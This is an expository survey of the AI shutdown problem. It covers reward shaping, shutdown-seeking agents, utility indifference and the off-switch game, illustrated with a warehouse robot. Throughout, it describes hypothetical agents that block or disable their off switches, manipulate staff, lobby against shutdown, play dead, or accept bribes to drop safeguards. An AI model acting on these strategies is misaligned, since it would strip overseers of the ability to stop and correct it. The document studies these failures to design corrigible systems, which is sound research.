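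The proof is easiest to follow by adding up a whole episode, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does. The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so nearly everything cancels. After N steps, what remains is:

total with bonuses = total without them + γ^N · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state's potential can't affect the agent's choices, because that state is the same whatever the agent does. But the last state may depend on the agent's actions, so its potential has to be zero. In an example from Grześ, an agent can finish in one place for a reward of 0 or in another for a reward of 100. If the first place has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the bonuses make the ending with no reward more attractive for any γ above 10/99. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024)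 points out that Grześ's correction, setting the last state's potential to zero, also covers episodes that end at different times, as they do when someone can switch the agent off.

Suppose a designer tries to disguise a shutdown bonus as shaping, by giving the off state a potential of 10 and the robot's starting state a potential of 0. If shutdown ends the episode, the off state's potential has to be 0, so there is no bonus. If the episode continues while the robot is off, and γ is 0.9, the robot receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it shuts down and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every later step. Discounted back to the moment of shutdown, those losses add up to 9 and cancel the bonus.

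This rules out one way of treating a shutdown bonus as only a training aid. A bonus guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged can't stop a robot from blocking its button, and one that does stop it has changed how the robot ranks being off against finishing the job, which is a change in its preferences. A bonus can also change the robot's preferences without changing what it does in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to all the reward changes that preserve the best behaviour in a given task, and some of these changes would alter the best behaviour in another task. With a ten-parcel job and c = 5, for example, the robot still blocks the button, but it would accept a smaller loss of reward to do so than with no bonus.

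### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

If too large a bonus makes the robot press its own button, a designer could accept this and make the button hard to reach. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system does useful work because people let it shut down in exchange. In the warehouse, the staff could lock the button in a cabinet until the robot had sorted ten parcels.

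Goldstein and Robinson want to put a lock on the shutdown button that only a dangerous system could open. To guard against hacking, they would put the button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. To guard against a system getting onto the internet, they would publish the shutdown procedure on a website. A system that acquired the dangerous ability would use it to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues had suggested a similar tripwire that used negative rewards. They thought it had an advantage over ordinary tripwires, which require someone to specify a forbidden act and enforce the ban against a system that may be clever enough to get round it.

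Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for example as computing power falling below a threshold. They think a designer could train for it by giving a large reward for each press. They add that a system with this goal has less reason to keep working after it has succeeded. A system that wants a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain it has made them, so it may keep counting or make more to be safe, whereas a system that has shut down can't do anything further. A system is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, since it would have to exist to believe it.

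Soares and colleagues had already rejected shutdown-seeking agents because they would manipulate people into switching them off. Staff usually switch off a robot that misbehaves, so a robot that wants to be off could start throwing parcels. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers would learn from this and change the robot's surroundings so that working served its goal better than misbehaving. The designers might respond to thrown parcels with a "slow shutdown", leaving the robot just enough computing power to stay on but too little to cause trouble. This answer is fair for thrown parcels but much weaker for a system whose first attempt to alarm people does serious damage, because the designers can't learn from a failure until it has happened.

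They concede that manipulation would also make the systems less useful, and they call this loss of usefulness a "safety tax". They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test the development process and then giving the deployed systems other goals, but admit that the deployed systems would have no tripwire. Thorstad argues more broadly that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax.

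Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a system whose first goal is to be shut down and whose second goal, if it fails at that, is to do its job. He would put the system inside two nested barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The inner barrier would be just weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could get through and reach the button, and the outer one would be as strong as possible. Because the shutdown goal is a failsafe, designers could combine it with any other methods they had for making the second goal safe.

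Ranking the goals this way doesn't make clear when "if it fails" begins to apply. Suppose being off is worth 1,000 to the robot and a finished shift is worth 10. An extra one-in-a-hundred chance of shutdown is then worth 0.01 × (1,000 − 10) = 9.9, nearly as much as a finished shift. The robot would neglect its parcels to keep trying the cabinet door, even if the door almost never opened. To get any work out of it, the staff must either make sorting its best route to shutdown or make every other route practically impossible.

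Training might also produce a slightly different goal from the one the designers intended. Goldstein and Robinson mention a system that learns to care about pressing the button rather than being shut down, and so disconnects the button so that it can keep pressing it. A system might also try to be shut down as many times as possible, or regard its copies as part of itself and try to destroy them too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and keeps running so that it can continue taking them. In all these cases, the agent would have a reason to remain running, which is the opposite of what its designers intended.

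Small changes to the environment can do similar damage. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that if a nearly optimal agent heads for shutdown in one setting, it will take at most slightly longer to shut down in a similar one, provided that it doesn't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state may be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, and the agent may then never shut down. Gunter and colleagues also describe Martin and colleagues' self-destructive agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

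A system that wants to be shut down may still do harm first. Conitzer points out that it might blow up the world to make sure it stays off, build other systems to check that it had succeeded, or spend years preparing conditions for a reliable shutdown. He would ask it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but those words are hard to define precisely. A system also told to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had done so. A shutdown-seeking system would let people switch it off, but Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may resist correction that would remove this goal, because it would then be less likely to be shut down.

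The design removes the need to match c to the value of each job, since being off is worth more than any job. But the designers now have to match the barriers to the system's abilities, which may be harder to estimate than a number of parcels. If the inner barrier is too weak, the system shuts down before doing any work. Conitzer expects that people would then be tempted to strengthen it and try again, until the barrier held in a dangerous system. If the barrier is too strong, the system can't reach the button but may still be able to manipulate the people it talks to. He also imagines a barrier that holds for years while people come to depend on the system for their survival, until the system finds a way through and switches itself off.

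## Compensation that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown

A *compensation term* uses the agent's own estimate instead of the designer's. If someone shuts the agent down, the term adds the utility the agent expected from continuing to run. The goal is *utility indifference*, which means the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

### From explosives to a shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. The explosives don't rule out a rebellion, because a clever system would first take control of the detonator or the guard. A system that didn't mind being blown up would leave both alone, since the extra step would make its plan more likely to fail. The designers could make the system indifferent by giving an explosion the same utility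 as a successful rebellion. But they would have to know what utility the system assigned to rebelling, and if they knew that, they would lower it instead.

Armstrong's method doesn't require that knowledge. He picks a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, and arranges for the explosives to go off if X happens. He then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that moment. Within each group, worlds without X keep their old utility u, and worlds with X get a new utility v:

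v = u − (average u with X) + (average u without X)

If the worlds in a group have an average utility of 10 without X and 0 with it, the correction adds 10 to every world with X. Both averages are then 10, so the system has no reason to care how likely X is. People can check the correction by comparing the two averages, even if they understand the system's utility function only roughly.

The calculation fails if the system works out in advance that X is certain, because no worlds without X are left to average over and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed.

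Designers could instead leave the utilities unchanged and make the system believe that X won't happen. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that this has the same effect but makes the system believe impossible things. An intelligent system might discover that people had tampered with its beliefs. It would still prefer to avoid X, so it might change the beliefs back.

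Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replaced the random event with a button that people press. Their agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for its work and a shutdown utility function U_S that rewards stopping. They considered adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, but thought the agent would still have a reason to search for kinds of interference that the penalties didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no reason to search for them, so they turned to Armstrong's idea.

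### Why the agent plans as if nobody will press

Let a be what the agent does before anyone can press the button. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first part is the normal utility the agent expects from a, given that nobody presses. The second is the shutdown utility it expects from a, given a press. If p is the probability of a press after a, the expected utility of a is

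(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, a] + p · (E[U_S | press, a] + f(a))

Substituting for f(a) cancels the expected shutdown utility and leaves

(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, a] + p · E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's choice. Before a press, the agent chooses whatever gives the highest normal utility, assuming no press will come.

In the previous section, blocking the warehouse robot's button and pressing it each lowered the robot's utility by 1. Suppose also that the button fails one time in a hundred, and that a failed press doesn't count as a press. After a press, stopping has a shutdown utility of 0 and carrying on has one of −5.

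| Act | Probability of no press | Normal utility given no press | Compensation after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the button | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button | 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot leaves the button alone, and would still do so if it saw the staff walking over. It would also leave the button alone if the job were worth 7 or 14, whereas a fixed bonus of 10 made it press the button at 7 and block it at 14. If someone does press the button, stopping is worth 0 + 10 and carrying on is worth −5 + 10, so the robot stops. The compensation is 10 in both cases because it depends only on what the robot did earlier, so it doesn't affect that choice.

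Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) presents the method as an algorithm. For each plan the agent might follow before a shutdown request, the algorithm finds the best plan for afterwards and calculates the compensation f. It then picks the combination with the highest total. (The last step as printed adds f to the normal utility after a request. This is apparently a mistake, because the derivation requires the shutdown utility there.) Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) had already applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people, because such agents have a reason to manipulate what people teach them.

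If the button always worked, the robot would have no chance of carrying on after a press, and it couldn't calculate its compensation. Holtman (2020) encountered this problem in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* when he simulated the 2015 formula with an agent that predicts the future perfectly, and so is often certain that the button will be pressed. He had the simulator use zero whenever the formula was undefined, and the agent resisted the button again.

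### Exact balance and small gains

The robot in the table leaves its button alone only because interfering would lower its score. If it could use the button's parts to sort an eleventh parcel, it would score 11 by dismantling the button and 10 by leaving it alone.

Carey shows how much can depend on this, using the system whose reward function may contain a sign error. He sets the system's reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would expect once it had reached the point where people can stop it. If avoiding that point would reduce the system's reward by a trivial amount, it goes there and lets people stop it, and the person expects to gain 0.9. If avoiding it would increase the reward by a trivial amount, the faulty system avoids it and can't be stopped. The person then has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 50, and no instructions she could give would make her expected gain positive.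 The extra reward might come from reusing the button's physical or computational resources.

Holtman found the same thing in a simulated car factory. The agent neither pressed nor disabled the button when doing so reduced one step's production by 1 per cent, but it did one or the other when either act raised production by 1 per cent. He suggests making interference harder by having people send regular signed messages that allow the agent to keep working, with a missing message counting as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption.

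Carey also considers compensating the system for everything it could have gained by avoiding shutdown, including by bypassing the shutdown button. The system would then be exactly indifferent, so nothing would determine what it does. If designers told it to defer to people whenever two options tie, it would have to defer all the time, because shutting down would tie with its best alternative whenever it could shut down. There would then be little point in making it autonomous.

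### A preference that reverses

Ignoring the chance of a shutdown also distorts how the robot weighs risk. Suppose it can work in one of two bays. In bay A, it is certain to keep running and sort five parcels. In bay B, it has a 0.01 chance of running and sorting ten parcels, and otherwise someone shuts it down before it sorts any. A robot that maximizes the expected number of parcels values A at 5 and B at 0.1. The compensated robot values A at 5 and B at 10, because it considers only what happens if it keeps running. It therefore chooses bay B, even though it will almost certainly sort nothing there.

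This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, so it is more than an unusual taste, such as not minding being off. The axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change how the agent ranks them. Here the third option is bay C, where the robot is certain to keep running but sorts nothing. A coin toss decides whether the robot gets its chosen bay or bay C.

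With A, the robot runs for certain and sorts 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 parcels on average. With B, its chance of running is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. Given that it runs, its average is

(0.005 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.505 ≈ 0.1

The robot now prefers A by 2.5 to about 0.1, although it preferred B by 10 to 5 without the coin. Bay C makes up half of each mixture but nearly all the cases in which the robot chooses B and keeps running, so it largely determines the average.

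No utility function over outcomes can produce both choices, because the value of shutdown in bay B depends on the gamble that led to it. That value is 10 when the robot chooses B directly and about 0.1 when there is a coin toss, even though in both cases the robot ends up off in bay B, having sorted nothing.

The reversal also makes it hard for the robot to keep to a plan. Before the toss, it prefers to go to bay A if the coin allows. Once the coin lands that way, it recalculates, and bay B scores 10 while bay A scores 5. A robot that foresaw this would give something up to lock the door of bay B before the toss.

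Armstrong's original method avoids the change of plan by calculating the correction separately for each history. If it is extended to a press whose probability varies, it puts the two results of the coin toss in different groups. Choosing B is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and choosing A is worth 2.5, so the robot prefers B both before and after the toss. But if a single draw settles everything at once, with a 0.5 chance of running and sorting no parcels, a 0.005 chance of running and sorting ten, and a 0.495 chance of shutdown, B's value drops back to about 0.1, even though the overall probabilities are the same. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lottery's value depends on the probabilities of its final outcomes, however many stages it takes to reach them.

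### Shutdown when things go badly

The absence of a button press may carry a lot of information about how well the agent's work is going, whereas a quantum measurement carries none. Suppose the robot can either sort carefully and finish ten parcels, or rush. Rushing has a 0.3 chance of getting twenty parcels sorted and a 0.7 chance of bringing down a shelf and sorting none. The staff press the button if and only if a shelf falls.

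Without a button, rushing is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 and the robot works carefully. With a button and a compensation term, it considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button. In those cases no shelf falls and it sorts twenty parcels, so it rushes. The button has made the robot more reckless even though the staff use it exactly as they should.

If the staff wouldn't press the button at the right moment, the agent can arrange for it to be pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that builds a small mechanical arm, bets on a coin toss, and has the arm press the button if it loses. Holtman tested this in his simulated factory. The agent could make ten cars as usual, or gamble on making twenty or none, with an arm that took no resources to build and pressed the button after a loss. An agent with no compensation term gambled when the chance of winning was 0.7 but not when it was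 0.6 or below. With the 2015 formula, the agent always gambled, even when the chance of winning was 0.3.

The remedy is to change the question the agent asks about the button. The formula asks what the agent can expect given that nobody presses, which selects the lucky cases. It could ask instead what would happen if something prevented a press, whether or not the work had gone well. Carey and Everitt discuss a version of this that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, which they call *causal indifference*. The agent maximises

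E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" means that someone sets the button from outside, regardless of what happened before. If the robot rushes, a shelf still falls seven times out of ten, but the button stays unpressed. Rushing is again worth 6, and careful work is worth 10.

Holtman's own compensation term has a similar effect. It calculates what the agent could have achieved from the moment someone pressed the button if it had carried on normally. His agent ignores the arm and judges the gamble by its odds, so it gambles when the chance of winning is above a half and is indifferent at exactly a half. It still builds the arm when it gambles, because in the simulation it can't gamble without building one. He expects that an agent that could gamble without the arm wouldn't spend resources on building it.

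Causal indifference also removes the reversal in the robot's choice of bay, because the chance of a press no longer affects the weight of each case. But it doesn't stop the robot from preferring bay B. If the robot would sort ten parcels there whenever nobody pressed the button, bay B is still worth 10 and bay A is worth 5. The robot plans much as if it had the false belief discussed on LessWrong, but its knowledge of the staff remains accurate.

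Neither version prevents manipulation that benefits the agent for some other reason. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person is equally likely to want the system on or off, and the system can interfere with her judgement before she decides. If it does, she may not ask for a shutdown she wants, in which case she loses 4 units of utility. Both kinds of indifferent system interfere because they get a small, separate reward for doing so, and both then obey whatever she asks. Her expected utility is −1/4, below the zero that Carey and Everitt take as the minimum for a beneficial system.

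They also prove that utility indifference is safe under four conditions (their Proposition 16):

- Any first step that is best for the agent, supposing that no request comes, leaves the person *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would be better off with the agent stopped.
- After any such step, the agent is still able to obey.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
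- Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves the person no worse than neutral on average.

If all four hold, a large enough penalty for staying on after a shutdown request makes the agent obey in every situation that actually arises. The proof is sound, but the first two conditions already assume most of what a designer would want the term to achieve. A robot that can mislead the staff violates the first, and one that can build a helper with no off switch may violate the second. The fourth excludes a system that people have come to depend on too heavily to switch off.

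### No reason to look after the button

Arbital's *Utility indifference* says that an AI system should neither prevent nor cause a press of its switch, and that it should want to keep the switch and its effect in place even if it can modify itself. The 2015 formula gives the system no incentive to keep them, because it cancels anything that matters only after a press.

Suppose the robot notices a loose wire that will make the button useless, and mending it would take as long as sorting one parcel. The robot's normal utility given no press is 9 if it mends the wire and 10 if it doesn't. With the wire loose, a press won't stop the robot, so its shutdown utility will be −5. But the formula subtracts the shutdown utility that the robot expected, which is also −5, so the total after a press is −5 + 10 − (−5) = 10, and the robot loses nothing by leaving the wire loose.

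The same reasoning applies if the robot builds a helper. Including a working off switch might mean one fewer parcel, so the robot would leave it out. The robot also stops labelling parcels for its human colleague, because it compares eight parcels with ten as if it were certain to keep running.

Soares and colleagues included control of successors among their five requirements and concluded that no proposal had yet satisfied all five. Researchers still use the list as a standard. Nayebi (2026), for example, restates it as the definition of corrigibility.

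Causal indifference does better here because it adds the robot's score when nobody presses the button to its score when somebody does, so the robot has to prepare for both. Mending the wire scores 9 + 0 = 9, and leaving it loose scores 10 − 5 = 5. Carey and Everitt prove that a causally indifferent agent won't build helpers that it can't stop, provided that some obedient plan exists and that the agent's best plans leave the person vigilant and able to switch it off safely. This condition is weaker than the one they set for utility indifference, since only one plan has to keep obedience possible.

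### Holtman's agent

Holtman claims to have solved the problem of preservation by changing what the term subtracts. His factory agent gets 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, each petrol car counts as −2. If the agent does nothing to influence them, they press it after six steps. Without compensation, the agent gives up some of its production to lobby for a later press. Holtman's compensation, paid at the moment of the press, is

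f = (what an agent with only the normal goal would get from now on) − (what an agent with only the shutdown goal would get from now on)

With this term, the agent did no lobbying in his simulations, however effective lobbying was.

The new subtraction gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Suppose someone offers the warehouse robot a software patch that would make it carry on sorting after a press. Without the patch, the robot's total after a press is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. With it, the total is −5 + 10 − 0 = 5, because the robot carries on sorting but the formula still subtracts the 0 that an obedient robot would have got. With an even chance of a press, the patch lowers the expected value of the robot's shift from 10 to 7.5, so the robot refuses it. The 2015 formula would have subtracted −5 instead, making the total 10 with or without the patch and leaving the robot indifferent.

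Holtman proves that his agent does its normal work before the shutdown button is pressed and follows the shutdown goal afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent always finds a best action that leaves its goal intact, that its rewards don't depend on which goal its software contains, and that nothing in its surroundings reacts to which goal that is.

Holtman found a failure when he dropped the last assumption. The agent built a device that would detect an agent with only the shutdown goal and sabotage its work. No such agent existed, so the device never went off. But the agent imagined one when it calculated its compensation, and the imagined sabotage lowered the amount it had to subtract. If the robot reduced the imagined result from 0 to −5 this way, its total after a press would rise from 10 to 15, and it would want the button pressed. Holtman's simulated agent did lobby for an earlier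 press. He fixed the compensation term by changing the imagined agent so that such a device can't tell it apart from the real one.

The agent may also give up its compensation term in exchange for enough of what it values. In one simulation, a visitor offered it free petrol cars to remove the term. It refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied against the button. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its goal, it refused offers below about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote extensive resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites, and would let blackmailers extract cars from it with barely credible threats.

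An agent can protect its shutdown goal without protecting the equipment needed to carry it out. If the loose wire would prevent even a robot with only the shutdown goal from stopping, that robot would also get −5, and the two losses would cancel as before. In Holtman's factory, the agent refused to give up one car to prevent a fault that would later end electric production, which it would need after the button was pressed. It was also indifferent between building a second petrol line that it could stop and one that it couldn't.

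Holtman's remedy is another penalty, which applies whenever an agent with only the shutdown goal would do worse than a set minimum. With this penalty, the factory agent prevented the fault and built the line that it could stop. But the penalty depends on how the designer measures a successful shutdown. A line making only petrol engines would not trigger it, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want helpers they can redirect, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

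Like the compensated robot, the agent judges the future poorly. It will stop production to improve a petrol line just before the button is pressed, though it knows exactly when the press will come and will never use the improvement. Holtman accepts this flaw for the sake of safety. He also reports a later finding that an agent can satisfy all of his requirements and still lobby for other reasons. His results show that a compensation term can lead an agent to preserve that term under stated conditions, but the agent in his simulations had perfect foresight and few possible actions.

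### Wanting things only while running

In his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from desires that are not. A woman may want her tooth fixed if she is going to be alive next month, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive. If she wants to finish writing a book, she does have a reason to stay alive, because she has to be alive to finish it. Williams called desires of the second kind *categorical*.

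The robot's original desire for sorted parcels resembles the wish to finish the book, but with the compensation term it seems to resemble the wish for a healthy tooth. The robot then wants to sort parcels well if it is running, which gives it no reason to keep running. This is an attractive way to understand indifference, and it makes the robot's tolerance of the button look less artificial.

The comparison fails when an act changes the chance of survival. Suppose a dentist offers the woman a treatment that gives perfect teeth to one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. Her desire for good teeth if she is alive doesn't commit her to accepting it, even if she has no categorical desires at all. It ranks the ways her life might go and leaves open how any of them compares with death. The compensated robot does have to accept the equivalent offer, which is bay B. Its term assigns a definite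 number to being off, equal to what it expects from running. (An agent that lacks any preference between the two is a different proposal, which a later section covers.)

That number also makes it hard to describe the robot as valuing shutdown. Earlier, a designer could try to defend a varying value by relabelling outcomes, such as "off when ten parcels were possible". For bay B, the labels would also have to mention the probabilities, because the coin toss changed the value of being off without changing what the robot could achieve there. Broome would ask why having faced a coin toss justifies valuing being off at ten parcels in one case and almost nothing in the other. It is hard to think of a reason other than the designer's wish to make the sums cancel.

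The compensation term handles jobs of different sizes much better than a fixed bonus does, even when the designer has misjudged the agent's goal. If Carey's faulty system expects 54 from a disastrous course of action, the term gives it 54 for stopping, though nobody else knows the figure. But the system won't stop if avoiding the button brings it even a trivial gain, and the term gives it no reason to keep the button working.

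## Preferences that depend on being asked to shut down

A compensation term balances out any effect that pressing the shutdown button has on a robot's utility, no matter who pressed it or why. By contrast, people who stop work when a colleague shouts "Stop!" usually have a reason to stop. They may think the colleague has noticed something they missed, or they may care about doing what the colleague asks. A designer could try to give a robot either reason.

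### A request as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the first reason. In the model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can carry out its plan without asking (for instance, by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

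Suppose the warehouse robot has generated a new plan for stacking pallets. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth 10 to the staff and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The staff know which value is correct.

| Option | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, if the staff never make mistakes | 10 | 0 | 6 |
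| Wait, if the staff choose wrongly at a rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

If the staff never make mistakes, they switch the robot off only when its plan would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such staff is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes about its plan, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is 95 per cent sure that its stacking plan is good still scores 9.5 for waiting and 9 for going ahead.

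Being off is always worth 0 to the robot, so its values don't change. It leaves the switch alone because the staff's decision depends on what the plan is worth. If a fault cut the power half the time regardless of the plan's worth, the score for going ahead would fall from 2 to 1, and the robot would have a reason to guard against the fault.

If the staff do make mistakes, waiting is better than going ahead only if their error rate, e, is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that leans towards its plan should wait only if the staff are wrong less often than it is. The robot that is 95 per cent sure will therefore accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. They don't think this is always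 a fault. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch.

A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people are more careful when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the model as a game in which chance first picks the value of the plan. According to Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, an irrational person in that game minimises utility, which they find unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider someone whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

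Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the person allows a plan of a given value, and π′ is how quickly that chance rises with the value. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because these interventions aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if they were random.

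If a designer keeps a robot very uncertain despite good evidence about what its customers want, the robot will serve them badly. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

The robot may also have other ways to learn about the objective. Suppose the staff are wrong one time in ten, so waiting is worth 5. Disabling the switch, reading the staff's records and then deciding would be worth 5.5 if the records misled the robot only one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model.

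### Why a robot might not ask

The proof that waiting benefits the robot is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the robot may not value learning, and that it may not learn what people actually prefer.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly when it gets evidence. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst results, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. In the extreme case, a robot considers only the worst possible result. If the staff might wrongly approve a bad plan even one time in a thousand, the worst result of waiting is −10. The worst result of switching itself off is 0, so the robot switches itself off without asking.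 Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build risk-sensitive robots, since many people are sensitive to risk.

He also doubts that any robot could be certain of revising its beliefs correctly, because the calculation is intractable in general and a sensible physical system should allow for its own faults. Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate calculation is much better than ignoring uncertainty. In their tests, a robot that used a single best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred, while several approximate methods that tracked uncertainty led to nearly the same decisions. They admit that how an AI system should keep updating its beliefs is an open problem.

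This part of Neth's objection depends on what happens after the person decides. If a refusal directly cuts the power, the robot doesn't have to draw any conclusion from it. In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick contrasts such traditional machines with agents that decide again after the request, and so have to agree to shut down. Such an agent could misunderstand the request or reason badly about it. Nalisnick adds that it may be hard to ensure that an agent carries out the plan it showed the person.

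Neth's second objection applies to both kinds of machine. He takes an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. But if Rob thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth only 40.5.

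Suppose the line is noisy, so that Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes". In the first case, asking remains worthwhile until Rob mishears about 31 per cent of answers. In the second, he books without asking once he mishears just over 1 per cent. A delay that reduced Alice's utility by more than half a unit would have the same effect.

Benavoli and colleagues correctly say that they allow for such mistakes from the start, but this weakens their result. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the case. They also show that a reasonable person can appear to make mistakes. Someone choosing between a cheap hotel and a comfortable one may be unable to rank them. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she may give different answers on different days. A robot with no uncertainty will take this for error and stop deferring to her. They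 propose letting people say that they can't compare two options.

Both objections assume that the robot has a roughly correct model of how people's decisions relate to what they value. Carey's system with a sign error in its reward function did not have one.

Nalisnick explains a distinction from Carey and Everitt that shows the limits of relying on evidence. A *shutdown-aligned* system is off whenever that would be better for the person. A *shutdown-instructable* system stops whenever the person tells it to, provided that stopping does no harm and that she is in a position to ask when she should. The robot in the off-switch game aims to be shutdown-aligned. If it has another decision to make after the person tells it to stop, and it is confident that she is wrong, her request gives it no reason to comply.

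### A request as something the agent values

Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when its owner tells it to. The dog's *unconditional* preference is to eat the thing, but its preference *conditional* on the owner's command is to drop it. We need not suppose that the dog learned anything about the object from the command.

Thorstad uses the example against Thornley's first theorem, according to which an agent will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. He thinks the theorem describes unconditional preferences, but a shutdown that people need in an emergency would normally begin with a request. He therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's decision tree, in which a person either asks the agent to shut down or doesn't. The agent takes this into account and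 then prevents the press, leaves the button alone or presses it.

Suppose the staff ask the warehouse robot to shut down, and it concludes that carrying on is worth −5 on average instead of 10. The request makes the staff more likely to press the button, so the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that they will press it if left alone and 0.3 if the robot blocks them. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, blocking it is worth 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5, and pressing it is worth 0. The robot therefore presses the button itself, which Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows.

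Now suppose the robot learns nothing from the request, and carrying on is still worth 10. Blocking the button scores 7 and leaving it alone scores 1, so the robot blocks it. But if the robot also counts resisting a request as a loss of 12, blocking scores −5, so it leaves the button alone.

The loss of 12 violates the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care what it did to the button, which Thornley calls *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*. In the first case the robot still satisfies this assumption, because it avoids blocking the button only to avoid a bad result. In the second, if the robot has been asked to stop, it prefers pressing the button to blocking it, even when everything else that happens is the same. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between the two.

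Thornley defends the assumption on practical grounds, arguing that developers would find it hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their own shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore urgent requests and cause a catastrophe. He says that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but it doesn't follow that they would care so little about people, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner won't eat them.

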